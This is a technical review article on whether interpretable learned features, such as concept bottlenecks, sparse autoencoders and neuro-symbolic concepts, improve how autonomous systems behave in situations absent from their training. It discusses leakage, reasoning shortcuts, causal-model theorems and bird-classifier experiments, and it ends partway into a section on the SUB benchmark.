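# Do interpretable learned features help autonomous systems in situations absent from their training?

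## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous systems often choose their actions with neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. No set of examples covers every situation such a system will meet. Some researchers hope that a system will cope better with situations absent from its training if it bases its decisions on *interpretable features*. An interpretable feature is an internal quantity of a model whose meaning a person can state and check, such as "cyclist ahead". An *opaque network* is a neural network whose internal quantities have no meanings that people have assigned or checked.

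One of Google's test cars once encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, driving rough figure eights in the road. As WardsAuto reported, no one had written code for such a case, and it was almost certainly rare in the training data too.

An opaque planner would handle the scene roughly like the current design described in *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), which chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths. For each path, the network compresses the camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and the route command into a few hundred numbers. It uses those numbers to compute separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress, and the car takes the path with the best total. The wheelchair, the broom and the duck all affect the numbers, but no one can identify a number that stands for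 any of them.

A planner with named concepts has an intermediate stage that people can read. From the same images, it might compute "person in lane" 0.9, "close to cyclist" 0.3 and "approaching stopped vehicle" 0.1 (the figures are invented), and then score the paths from these numbers alone. A person can read the numbers and object that there is no cyclist. None of the named concepts covers the duck, so the planner scores the paths without that information.

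The real car waited until the road was clear. This is weak evidence for named features, even leaving aside that the developer reported it, because an opaque network with a rule to slow down or stop when in doubt might also have waited. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), published when the project was still Google's, describes such a rule. It also describes sorting every moving object into vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian to predict its movement, which is a small set of named features. According to Fortune (2016), the project's Chris Urmson emphasised "anomaly detection", in which the car did not have to recognise an oddity, only to detect that something was out of the ordinary and slow down.

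### Kinds of interpretable feature

The definition requires a meaning that a person can both state and check, and checking is harder. A person can check it by comparing the feature's value with the world, or by changing the value and watching what follows. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, base their definition on the second kind of check. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output.

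The most direct way to get interpretable features is to have people label concepts before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs, for knee X-rays and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for photographs of birds. A *disentangled representation* is a learned encoding in which separate numbers track separate factors of a scene, such as position and colour. It needs no concept labels, but someone still has to find out which number tracks which factor. An *object list* records the class, place and speed of each thing around a vehicle. Driving software with separate perception and planning modules can pass this list from one to the other. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that when a single network does the whole job, engineers lose these interfaces and the chance to test each module at them. A *readable program*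 is a decision rule that people can inspect, such as a short decision tree or a line of code that brakes when the gap ahead falls below ten metres.

The remaining kind comes from networks that are already trained. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an opaque network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It approximates the activations *x* by *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary and most entries of *z* are zero. Researchers then name an entry of *z* based on the scenes in which it is strongest. Motzkus and Bernhard found a group of entries in driving networks that respond to a car ahead, and one that responds to yellow road markings at left turns. They also caution that entries are not guaranteed to all have a clear meaning.

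One of their "car ahead" features also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to the training data, where a close car in front often appears with a junction or a light. That makes the close car a *spurious cue*, a property that accompanies the right answer in training but not in general. The name "car ahead" described the scenes in which the feature was active, but not its effect on the traffic-light score.

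Developers also reuse *foundation-model features*, the internal outputs of a large network already trained on broad data. These features may work well on new tasks, but they remain opaque until someone assigns them meanings and checks that those meanings are right.

### The concept bottleneck

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts from the input and then decides from those concepts. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, survey more than 100 works on the design. It has two parts:

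*c* = *g*(*x*) and *y* = *f*(*c*), so that *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The encoder *g* maps the input *x*, such as a camera image, to a list *c* with one number per concept. The predictor *f* maps *c* to the decision *y*. Usually *g* is a deep network as hard to interpret as any other, while *f* is often a simple weighted sum. A person can therefore see that the model detected a cyclist and how much that affected the decision, but not what in the image led to the detection.

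Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its predictions, including the errors. In joint training, *f* and *g* learn together to minimise the decision error plus λ times the concept error. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary opaque network with a narrow middle.

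The design makes the strong assumption that, once the concepts are known, the input adds no information relevant to the decision. Knab and colleagues write this as *y* ⊥ *x* | *c*. The assumption fails if the right response to the woman in the wheelchair depends on where the duck goes next and the concept list doesn't include animals.

In a *concept intervention*, a person corrects a wrongly predicted concept while the model is in use, and the model then recomputes its decision. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model assigns the concept "bed" a strength of 0.8 in a photograph of a living room. The user sets the value to 0, and the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining. Koh and colleagues note that such a correction changes only a number inside the model, not the world, and that it gives meaningful results only if the predicted concepts track the true ones. In a moving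 car, somebody must also notice the error before the car acts on it.

*Leakage* is information that reaches the decision through or around the concepts without being part of their stated meaning. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case where the concepts should have been useless. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both was therefore "no" for every image, so a predictor given only those answers could do no better than 50%. The researchers trained the encoder on the concepts alone, so that the odd-or-even task could not influence it. A predictor then trained on the encoder's outputs reached 69%.

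The surplus came from the form of the outputs. An encoder of this type gives a probability and not a yes or no, and the probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the class. A 9 presumably sits nearer to "is a 4" than a 0 does. Small differences between probabilities that all amount to "no" thus carry a rough map of the data, and the predictor learned to use it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the effect as

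*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

which is the uncertainty about *y* that remains after the yes-or-no concepts *c*, less the uncertainty that remains once the probabilities *ĉ* are known too. With the digits, the first term is one full bit, and a success rate of 69% implies a leak of at least a tenth of a bit.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage, which most work on these models treats as a defect, can be benign if training also makes the model decide well when a person has set all the concepts. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless some information about scales reaches its predictor another way. The argument is persuasive for familiar conditions but weaker for unfamiliar ones, because a predictor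 learns to use leaked information from regularities in the training data, which may not hold elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as legitimate the concern that leakage may encourage reliance on spurious cues, and cites earlier work in which leakage made interventions less effective when conditions shifted.

### Deciding through features, or explaining afterwards

A system can display "cyclist ahead" even if the cyclist had no effect on its decision. Weld and Bansal distinguish models that are interpretable in themselves from explanations that map an inscrutable model onto a simpler one. An explanation of the second kind necessarily differs from how the system works, and they ask how a user could know that it leaves out nothing important.

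Changing a predicted concept tests whether the decision depends on it. Koh and colleagues describe a network that predicts the concepts and the decision in parallel from the same input, so changing a concept leaves the decision unchanged. In a bottleneck, the change passes through *f* and can alter the decision. The test becomes unreliable if a side channel connects the input to the decision, because the decision can then use the same information without the concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net, a planner put into a test vehicle. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net's last stage has to use the concepts, so it belongs with the bottlenecks in this respect.

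Sparse autoencoders fall in between. Their features are learned after training, and nobody chooses them in advance. But Motzkus and Bernhard insert the autoencoder into the driving network, so the network uses these features to make its decision, and switching one off can change the chosen path.

The distinction limits what each approach could achieve. An explanation that only accompanies a decision does not change it, so it cannot by itself make a car behave better around a wheelchair and a duck. It can at most inform a person in time to take over, or help an engineer repair the model later.

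### Three kinds of novelty

A situation is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same range of situations as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. Out-of-distribution situations can have little in common with each other, and when studying named features, it helps to divide these situations by what the model lacks.

A *changed detail* is a difference from training that is irrelevant to the right decision, such as a new background. For example, the woman crosses in front of a brick wall instead of the hedges in the training scenes. A *new combination* consists of familiar elements that never occurred together in training. *AI Autonomy* (2022) gives an example that it calls contextual novelty: a deer, which the system reliably recognizes, on a crowded city street. A *missing feature* means that the situation contains something relevant for which the model has no feature.

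Which kind a situation falls into depends on the model as much as on the scene. For a planner with features for wheelchairs, animals and erratic movement, the duck chase is a new combination. If the planner lacks the feature for erratic movement, the same scene has a missing feature, which is serious because the woman's path is what the car most needs to predict. A missing feature for ducks may matter little if "person in lane" is enough to make the car wait. An unseen class of object does not always mean a missing feature, because a bird of an unknown species may still have a known wing colour and beak.

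Other schemes classify novelty differently. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, counted as novel anything that violates an agent's assumptions about the world. It sorted novelties by what had changed, from objects and agents to goals and events. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes novelty in the world, in the observation and in the agent's internal state. In one of its categories, "ignored novelty", the world or the observation is new but the agent's internal state does not count as new. This category closely fits the missing feature, and would include a duck that leaves every number in *c* unchanged.

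Instead of ignoring a new kind of object, a system can mistake it for a familiar one. In *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, Kumar (2016) reports that Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, calls this the open category problem. A classifier that has learned a thousand kinds of object will assign any new object to one of those thousand. More data does not necessarily help. When Dietterich's team gave new classes to a random forest, a classifier that pools many decision trees, it became more confident in its wrong answers as its training set grew. A concept encoder can fail in the same way, for example by labeling a wheelchair as a cyclist.

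### The hope, and the three claims inside it

The idea predates current networks. Knab and colleagues trace it to work around 2009 that described animals by their attributes, so that a classifier could recognise a species from its description without having seen a picture of it. Koh and colleagues note that bottleneck models had long been most popular for tasks with few examples, because shared concepts might carry over to unseen contexts.

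DARPA's explainable AI programme, which began in May 2017, aimed instead to make AI systems explainable to their users while keeping performance high. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable systems as ones that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams worked on methods, some for analysts who sift data and others for operators who send autonomous vehicles on missions. The operators were to learn what to delegate to the vehicles and when to trust them. Nobody promised that explainability would make the vehicles drive or fly better. Gunning and Aha saw a tension between explainability and performance, because the most accurate methods were often the least explainable.

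Research on semantic abstraction renewed the promise of better behaviour. *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems* describes FLASH, a project by the research institute SRI in a later DARPA programme called TIAMAT. The researchers want a system to understand a chair as something that serves as a seat, whether it is a recliner or a stack of rocks. They hope such abstractions will work in a bombed building unlike anything in training, but SRI reports no trial there.

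Three claims run together in this history.

- *Better action*: a system that decides through interpretable features acts better in situations absent from its training.
- *Foreseeable failure*: such features make it easier for people to tell in advance where the system will go wrong.
- *Warranted trust*: such features justify relying on the system after a limited amount of training and testing.

Testing whether features improve a system's actions requires running two systems, alike in data and size but with different features, in the same unfamiliar situations. No one has to interpret the features for this test, since a disentangled representation could improve a drone's flying even if no one knew what its numbers meant. To test whether features help people foresee failures, the experiment has to show the features to some participants and not to others, then count how often each group correctly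 predicts what the system will do.

Weld and Bansal's paper describes a readable model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk, probably because asthma patients got prompt and aggressive treatment, for which it had no feature. It was accurate on test data but would have been dangerously wrong for an asthma patient without that treatment. Its interpretable features did nothing to prevent this error, but any doctor who looked at the asthma term could foresee it and set the term to zero.

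*Warranted trust* is reliance on a system that matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) treat trust as a belief that an explicit or implicit contract will hold, and say that warranted trust can come from two sources, the system's reasoning and its observed behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) states the causal condition that the system's trustworthiness must produce the trust. Someone who relies on a good car because of its paintwork does not meet this condition, even if they trust the car the right amount.

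Interpretable features matter most here when the record of behaviour is short, because inspecting the system's reasoning might make up for the missing evidence. This works only if the decision really depends on the visible features, which leakage can undermine, and no relevant feature is missing. To support the claim, a researcher has to compare how far people rely on the system with how reliable it is in the situations concerned. A rise in trust is not enough by itself. Weld and Bansal cite a finding by the psychologist Koehler that people think a statement more likely to be true once someone has given them an explanation for it.

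## Theory: when human-readable features should carry over to new situations

The argument that named features should improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations starts from a rule of probability. For an input *x*, a right decision *y* and a list of concepts *c*,

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over every combination of values the concepts can take. As noted earlier, a concept bottleneck model assumes that its concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the decision. In that case *x* drops out of the first factor:

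*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *c*) *P*(*c* | *x*).

Roughly speaking, the model's encoder estimates *P*(*c* | *x*) and its predictor estimates *P*(*y* | *c*). Suppose engineers train such a model in one town and use it in another, where the images look different. It will still decide correctly if three conditions hold in the new town.

- *Completeness*: the concepts still contain everything that matters for the decision.
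- *Stable rule*: *P*(*y* | *c*) is the same as it was in training.
- *Correct reading*: the encoder still estimates *P*(*c* | *x*) accurately.

The new images do not have to resemble the training images. If a woman crosses in front of a brick wall instead of a hedge, only the encoder has to handle the change in background.

New combinations of concepts are harder to handle. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and most will never occur in training. The data give no estimate of *P*(*y* | *c*) for those combinations, so the rule linking concepts to the output must be known for them as well as stable. A predictor that computes a weighted sum extends the rule by adding the effects it learned for each concept. This works if each concept's effect doesn't depend on the others. It may fail for a deer on a crowded street, where the crowd makes it unsafe to swerve.

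The derivation doesn't depend on the features' names, so uninterpreted numbers that meet the same conditions would work equally well. People's role in the argument is to supply promising candidate features. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, suggest that human concepts are unlikely to be mixed up with spurious cues, because people have experienced such varied situations. This is plausible for a person's concept of a wheel, but a network's wheel detector has learned only from the training images, so it may still rely on spurious cues.

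### How the conditions fail

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, call concepts complete if they carry at least as much information about the label as the input does, or *I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *Y*). Completeness depends on the range of situations as well as the concepts, so a list without animals may be complete on a fenced motorway but not on the street with the duck. Leakage can supply the missing information, but they found that on unfamiliar inputs it can make the decision wrong even after a person has corrected every concept.

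A missing concept can also make the rule unstable. If *u* is the missing concept, then

*P*(*y* | *c*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *c*, *u*) *P*(*u* | *c*), summed over *u*.

In the pneumonia model described earlier, *c* was a history of asthma and *u* was prompt, aggressive treatment. In a hospital that treats asthma patients like everyone else, *P*(*u* | *c*) is different, so the model should assign a different risk to asthma even though the disease itself is the same.

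Even with a complete list of concepts, the rule for predicting the label from them can change if the label causes the concepts. For example, suppose a sign appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. If half the patients in a clinic are sick, a patient with the sign has a 90% chance of being sick. If only one patient in ten is sick, the chance falls to 50%, even though doctors detect the sign just as accurately. The rule is often more stable in driving, because a pedestrian in the road is a reason to stop however common pedestrians are. But driving rules have exceptions, such as an ambulance being allowed to pass a red light.

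People can look for these failures in a readable model, as with the asthma term. An engineer can notice that a list includes no animals, or that a rule about red lights does not suit an ambulance. Incorrect reading is harder to notice because a concept keeps its name while the evidence behind it changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to tell cyclists from pedestrians. In the training images, 95% of the cyclists are on a cycle path and 95% of the pedestrians are on a pavement. In the test images, 95% of the cyclists are on the pavement and 95% of the pedestrians are on the cycle path. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly but only 5% of the test images.

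Another model uses the concepts "wheels", "handlebars" and "saddle". Every cyclist in the images has all three and no pedestrian has any. The model reads each concept correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and it goes with the majority. It is right when all three readings are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%.

If the background does not affect the readings, the model scores 97.2% in the test as well.

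However, the encoder has to learn "wheels" from images in which wheels and cycle paths nearly always appear together. The concept label is just as easy to guess from the background as the label "cyclist" is. If the concept readers lean on the background and their accuracy falls to 60% in the test, the model scores

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%.

This is far better than 5%, but only slightly better than a single reader. If each reader's accuracy falls to 40%, the majority vote does worse than a single reader, and the model scores 35.2%.

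Training on varied examples of each concept can prevent some of this. Prams and wheelchairs have wheels but use the pavement, so an encoder also trained on them is less likely to associate wheels with cycle paths. An opaque network could get a similar benefit by learning to predict the concepts as an extra task, without having to base its decisions on those predictions.

The calculation also assumes that the readers' errors are independent. If all three readers always fail on the same images, they are no better than one reader, and the model scores 90% in training and 60% in the test. Partial overlap can be worse. If each reader is wrong on 10% of images and the errors always fall in pairs, two readers are wrong on 15% of images and the model scores only 85%. If each reader is right on only 60% of images, the same pattern lowers the model's score to 40%. Errors that rarely coincide would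 help, but darkness, blur and misleading backgrounds tend to affect all the readers at once.

The background alone makes the readers' errors slightly dependent. Readers that score 90% in training and 60% in the test must be right about 92% of the time against the usual background and 58% against the unusual one. If their errors are otherwise independent, the model scores about 96% in training and 64% in the test. Most of this drop comes from the readers' lower accuracy and little from the dependence between their errors, though a strong common cause of error would change that.

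### Choosing the concepts

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar treat the choice of concepts as a linear regression problem. Their inputs come from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP internally represents each image as a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in that space, and its value for an image depends on how far the image lies along that direction.

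The first theorem assumes that the right answer is a weighted sum of the *d* numbers, without noise, that the inputs spread equally in all directions, and that there are fewer training examples than dimensions. It compares a model that learns a weight for each of the *d* numbers with one that learns a weight for each concept.

A model that uses a small set of concepts has fewer weights to learn, so it should need fewer examples. But it can't learn any part of the true rule that its concepts don't cover. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that small sets should do better with little data and large sets with more. They found this pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 20, 30 and 50 concepts.

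Their exact formula for the error is unreliable, though, because the proof replaces the pseudo-inverse of a product of matrices with the product of their pseudo-inverses, which is not valid in general. For example, if 20 concepts cover the true rule completely, then 20 independent noise-free examples are enough to solve for the 20 weights. The error should then be zero, but the formula gives an error above zero. The direction of the result still holds, and in this case a small, complete set of concepts has a larger advantage than the formula implies.

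The second theorem concerns spurious cues, such as the background when most dogs in the training images are outdoors and most cats are indoors. Under a linear model with normally distributed variables, the bias that the background adds to the learned rule is proportional to the overlap between the direction of the concept and the direction of the background, so it is zero when the two are at right angles.

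To test this, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained models on 1,700 images of cats and dogs and varied the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. They checked by hand that the concepts did not describe the surroundings. The models with concepts did better than models that used CLIP's full output, and the gap grew as the imbalance increased. In twelve further tests with animals or vehicles in new surroundings, the gap was typically more than ten percentage points.

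These results are encouraging for known spurious cues. The researchers knew that the background was misleading and kept it out of the concepts, but nobody can deliberately exclude a cue they don't suspect. Any unnamed direction at right angles to the background would also satisfy the theorem, so the names help mainly by making the unwanted directions easy to find.

The benefit of a well-chosen list of concepts also depends on how accurately the model measures them. In the paper's analysis, random noise in a concept multiplies its learned weight by σ²/(σ² + σᵤ²), where σ² is the variance of the true concept and σᵤ² that of the noise. Noise with the same variance as the concept therefore halves the weight. The weights of the other concepts also shift, even if the model measures those concepts perfectly.

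### Must a robust system have a causal model?

A rule that works in many different conditions presumably reflects cause and effect, not only correlations in the training data. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They define a causal model as a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

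In this setup, an agent makes a decision from partial observations and receives a utility, a number for how well things turned out. It then faces *local interventions*, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables, such as fixing it at one value or shifting it by a constant. The agent knows which change has occurred and must decide well under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, without retraining.

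The proof works because the decisions of such an agent reveal probabilities. Take an invented case in which a car approaches a blind corner. If a pedestrian is behind the corner, stopping is better by 9 units of utility. If not, going is better by 1. Stopping is therefore the better choice once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 10%. A tester now places a pedestrian behind the corner in a fraction *q* of trials and leaves the other trials alone. If *p* is the natural probability of a pedestrian, the total probability is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. Suppose an optimal car switches from going to stopping when *q* reaches 5%. Then

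0.05 + 0.95*p* = 0.10, so *p* ≈ 5.3%.

The tester has used only the car's decisions to work out how often pedestrians stand behind the corner. Richens and Everitt extend this method to many variables and mixtures, and also recover which variables influence which.

They show that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the optimal decisions under all the mixtures determine the full causal model of everything that affects the utility. If the agent is slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

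The theorem's assumptions exclude much of driving, because it applies only if the agent's decision does not influence the environment, and a braking car changes what the driver behind it does. Richens and Everitt expect that they can drop this assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. They also note that adding a variable to the environment is not naturally a local intervention. The theorem would therefore not cover the case of a missing feature, such as a duck appearing in a world that had no ducks.

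According to a later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), how much causal knowledge an agent needs depends on its capabilities. For instance, an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to learn how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

None of this shows that the causal model is readable. Richens and Everitt claim that "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, but they prove that the agent's decision rule is *informationally equivalent* to a causal model, meaning that anyone who could query the rule under every mixture could work out the model. A compressed file is equivalent to a text in the same way, but nobody can read the text without decompressing the file.

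In the blind-corner example, the tester already knew that the hidden variable was a pedestrian, knew the utilities, and could intervene. The tester supplied the readable name, and the car need not contain any single number that represents the pedestrian. The theorem also holds for any agent architecture, so it applies to a robust opaque network as well as to a bottleneck.

A readable feature also doesn't have to be causal. For instance, "cycle path" is readable, but it is the feature that fails in the worked example.

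The theorem thus supports the view that a very robust system needs causal knowledge, but it gives no reason to prefer named features to unnamed ones. It also gives little help with warranted trust, because its premise is that the system is robust. A buyer who does not yet know whether a car is robust cannot assume this, and establishing it would require tests under a very large set of changes.

### Finding the factors without labels

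Labelling concepts is expensive, so researchers have tried to train networks to separate the factors of a scene using only unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

Two factors are enough to see why. Let *z*₁ be the position of a car and *z*₂ its brightness, and suppose they vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Now define

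*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A process that generates images from *u* and *v*, by first converting them back into position and brightness, produces the same distribution of images as one that starts from *z*₁ and *z*₂. The images alone therefore cannot be used to determine which pair generated them. But moving the car changes both *u* and *v*, so neither tracks position alone. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just for bell curves.

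They added that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real images may have structure that a suitable method can use. They then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels, they could not reliably identify the well-separated models. They also found no evidence that better separation reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

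The numbers *u* and *v* contain all the information in *z*₁ and *z*₂, so a decision rule can recover the position as (*u* + *v*)/√2 and ignore brightness. If training teaches the network that combination, its decisions will hold up when brightness changes. But the car's position is harder for a person to read from one number, so the result is a bigger problem for foreseeing failures than for acting well.

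### Right answers from wrong concepts

Another way to avoid concept labels is to give the model the rule from concepts to decision and let it learn the concepts from the decisions alone. *Neuro-symbolic* models, which combine a neural network with logical reasoning, often work this way. The network identifies the concepts, and the logic derives a decision that complies with rules such as traffic law. One common type computes the same sum as the formula at the start of this section, with *P*(*y* | *c*) fixed by the rules. This design keeps the rule the same in new situations, but makes it less certain that the network will identify the concepts correctly.

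*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) examines *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model gets the best possible score on its training data using concepts that do not have their intended meaning. In the main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the right decision every time. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

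One can count the possible shortcuts by listing the ways to assign concepts to scenes without changing any decision in the training data. Two yes-or-no concepts give four kinds of scene, and in three of them the correct decision is to stop. The network can assign any of the three stopping combinations of concepts to each of those three scenes, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments with perfect decisions. Only one of the 27 has the right concepts for every scene. More training images of the same four kinds would not reduce the number.

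One remedy is to make the network detect each concept separately, so that a red light cannot affect the pedestrian concept or vice versa. In this small example, that removes all 26 shortcuts. But if pedestrians appear in the training data only when the light is red, a network that never detects a pedestrian still makes perfect decisions on that data, because the car already stops for the red light.

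The experiments by Marconato and colleagues followed the same pattern. In one task, three types of neuro-symbolic model had to add two handwritten digits, and the training data included every pair of digits. Between 83% and 100% of the models that learned the task nearly perfectly used shortcuts. When the researchers made the models read the digits separately, none used shortcuts. With only 16 of the 100 pairs in training, the shortcuts returned. One type of model had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

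They also tested a model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as "road clear". It scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When they added concept labels to the training, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. These were ordinary test scenes, so the figures don't directly measure performance in unfamiliar ones. But they show that a model can choose actions about as well with poor concepts as with better ones. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that a model's concepts mean what their names suggest.

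Ordinary concept bottleneck models train on concept labels, which Marconato and colleagues accept is a powerful remedy. If the labels cover every concept in every possible combination, only the correct assignment remains, but such labels are often impractical to collect. Training a model on several tasks that use the same concepts can also help. Models trained to predict both the sum and the product of two digits scored above 98 on the digits.

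Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended the analysis to models that also learn the rule. In their example, the model has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can score perfectly on these by recording each digit as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second value from the first. It then fails on every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one, because the result is −1 instead of 1. The model fails on this new combination of familiar elements even though a person could easily describe its concepts and its simple rule.

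Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the *intended semantics* if each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from reordering or relabelling, and the rule accounts for the relabelling. Such a model gives the right answer for every combination of concepts. It could use 1 for "no cyclist" and 0 for "cyclist" and still drive correctly, although it would mislead a person who assumed the opposite. The researchers proved conditions under which training must lead to the intended semantics, but in their experiments existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even when combined with several remedies.

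In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review these remedies and conclude that finding an effective one that doesn't require extensive labelling is still an open problem. They also point out a problem for formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system obeys a rule. A proof that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active does not protect pedestrians if the concept responds to something else.

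Concept labels do not entirely remove this uncertainty. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron is active for every one of them, and the data cannot show whether it stands for "doctor" or for "male". The same problem arises with a "cyclist" concept if cyclists and cycle paths always appear together in the training images. To find out what the concept responds to, someone has to show the model an empty cycle path or a cyclist somewhere else.

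## Experiments on image classifiers that decide through named concepts

Koh and colleagues ran an early test of what concept predictions depend on, using bird photographs from CUB, a collection of 11,788 images of 200 species. The 112 bird concepts mentioned earlier also came from CUB. It is still the standard test bed for concept bottleneck models, so any quirk in its labels affects much of the evidence below.

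### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. During training, each species had its own randomly chosen kind of place, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, the researchers shuffled the pairings, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains. The birds stayed the same, so this is a changed detail, but a severe one, because the background identified the species perfectly in training and matched a different species in the test.

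The comparison model was a standard network that learned only the species. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model classified correctly. The figures for original photographs come from separate models trained on the unaltered collection.

| Model | Original photographs | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.5 | 37.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1 | 51.8 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7 | 50.4 |
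| Independent bottleneck | 76.0 | 51.8 |

On the new backgrounds, the bottlenecks were 13 to 15 percentage points ahead, a gap far larger than the variation between training runs. They still misclassified about half the birds. On the original photographs, they were 2 to 7 points behind.

Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. If twenty species have red wings, "red wing" appears in training against twenty kinds of background, so its link to any one of them is weak. But each species had its own kind of background, and all photographs of a species had the same concept labels, so the background still determined every concept in the training data. A network could have learned to predict "red wing" from those twenty kinds of background, although wing colour is presumably easier to learn. The bottlenecks got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph on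 the new backgrounds, compared with about four on the original photographs. Some of that increase may come from reliance on the background, and some from the cutting and pasting.

The experiment also lacked an important control. Koh and colleagues had trained an opaque network with the concepts as an extra task, and it was the most accurate model on the original photographs, at 83.8%. They left it out of the background test because it does not support concept interventions. Without it, the test can't show whether the bottlenecks did better than the standard network because they learned from concept labels or because they decided through concepts.

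Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports their caution with a simpler task, telling waterbirds from landbirds after training on photographs in which waterbirds tend to appear against water. Two kinds of concept model had concepts for both the birds and the backgrounds, and both relied on the backgrounds. Retraining them with only the bird concepts raised their scores on the worst group, the pairing of bird type and background type they handled least well, by 0.06 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining with only the background concepts lowered those scores by 0.08 to 0.12, while results on the kinds of picture common in training barely changed.

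Deleting the weights of the background concepts without retraining raised the score for landbirds over water by 0.40, but lowered the scores for waterbirds by 0.23 over land and 0.53 over water. The names were still useful, because the researchers could use them to identify which concepts to remove. However, as with the cats and dogs described earlier, the researchers already knew that the background was misleading.

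### Birds with one changed attribute

Changing an image's background does not change which concepts are correct for it. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which a familiar species has one familiar attribute that it never had in training, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

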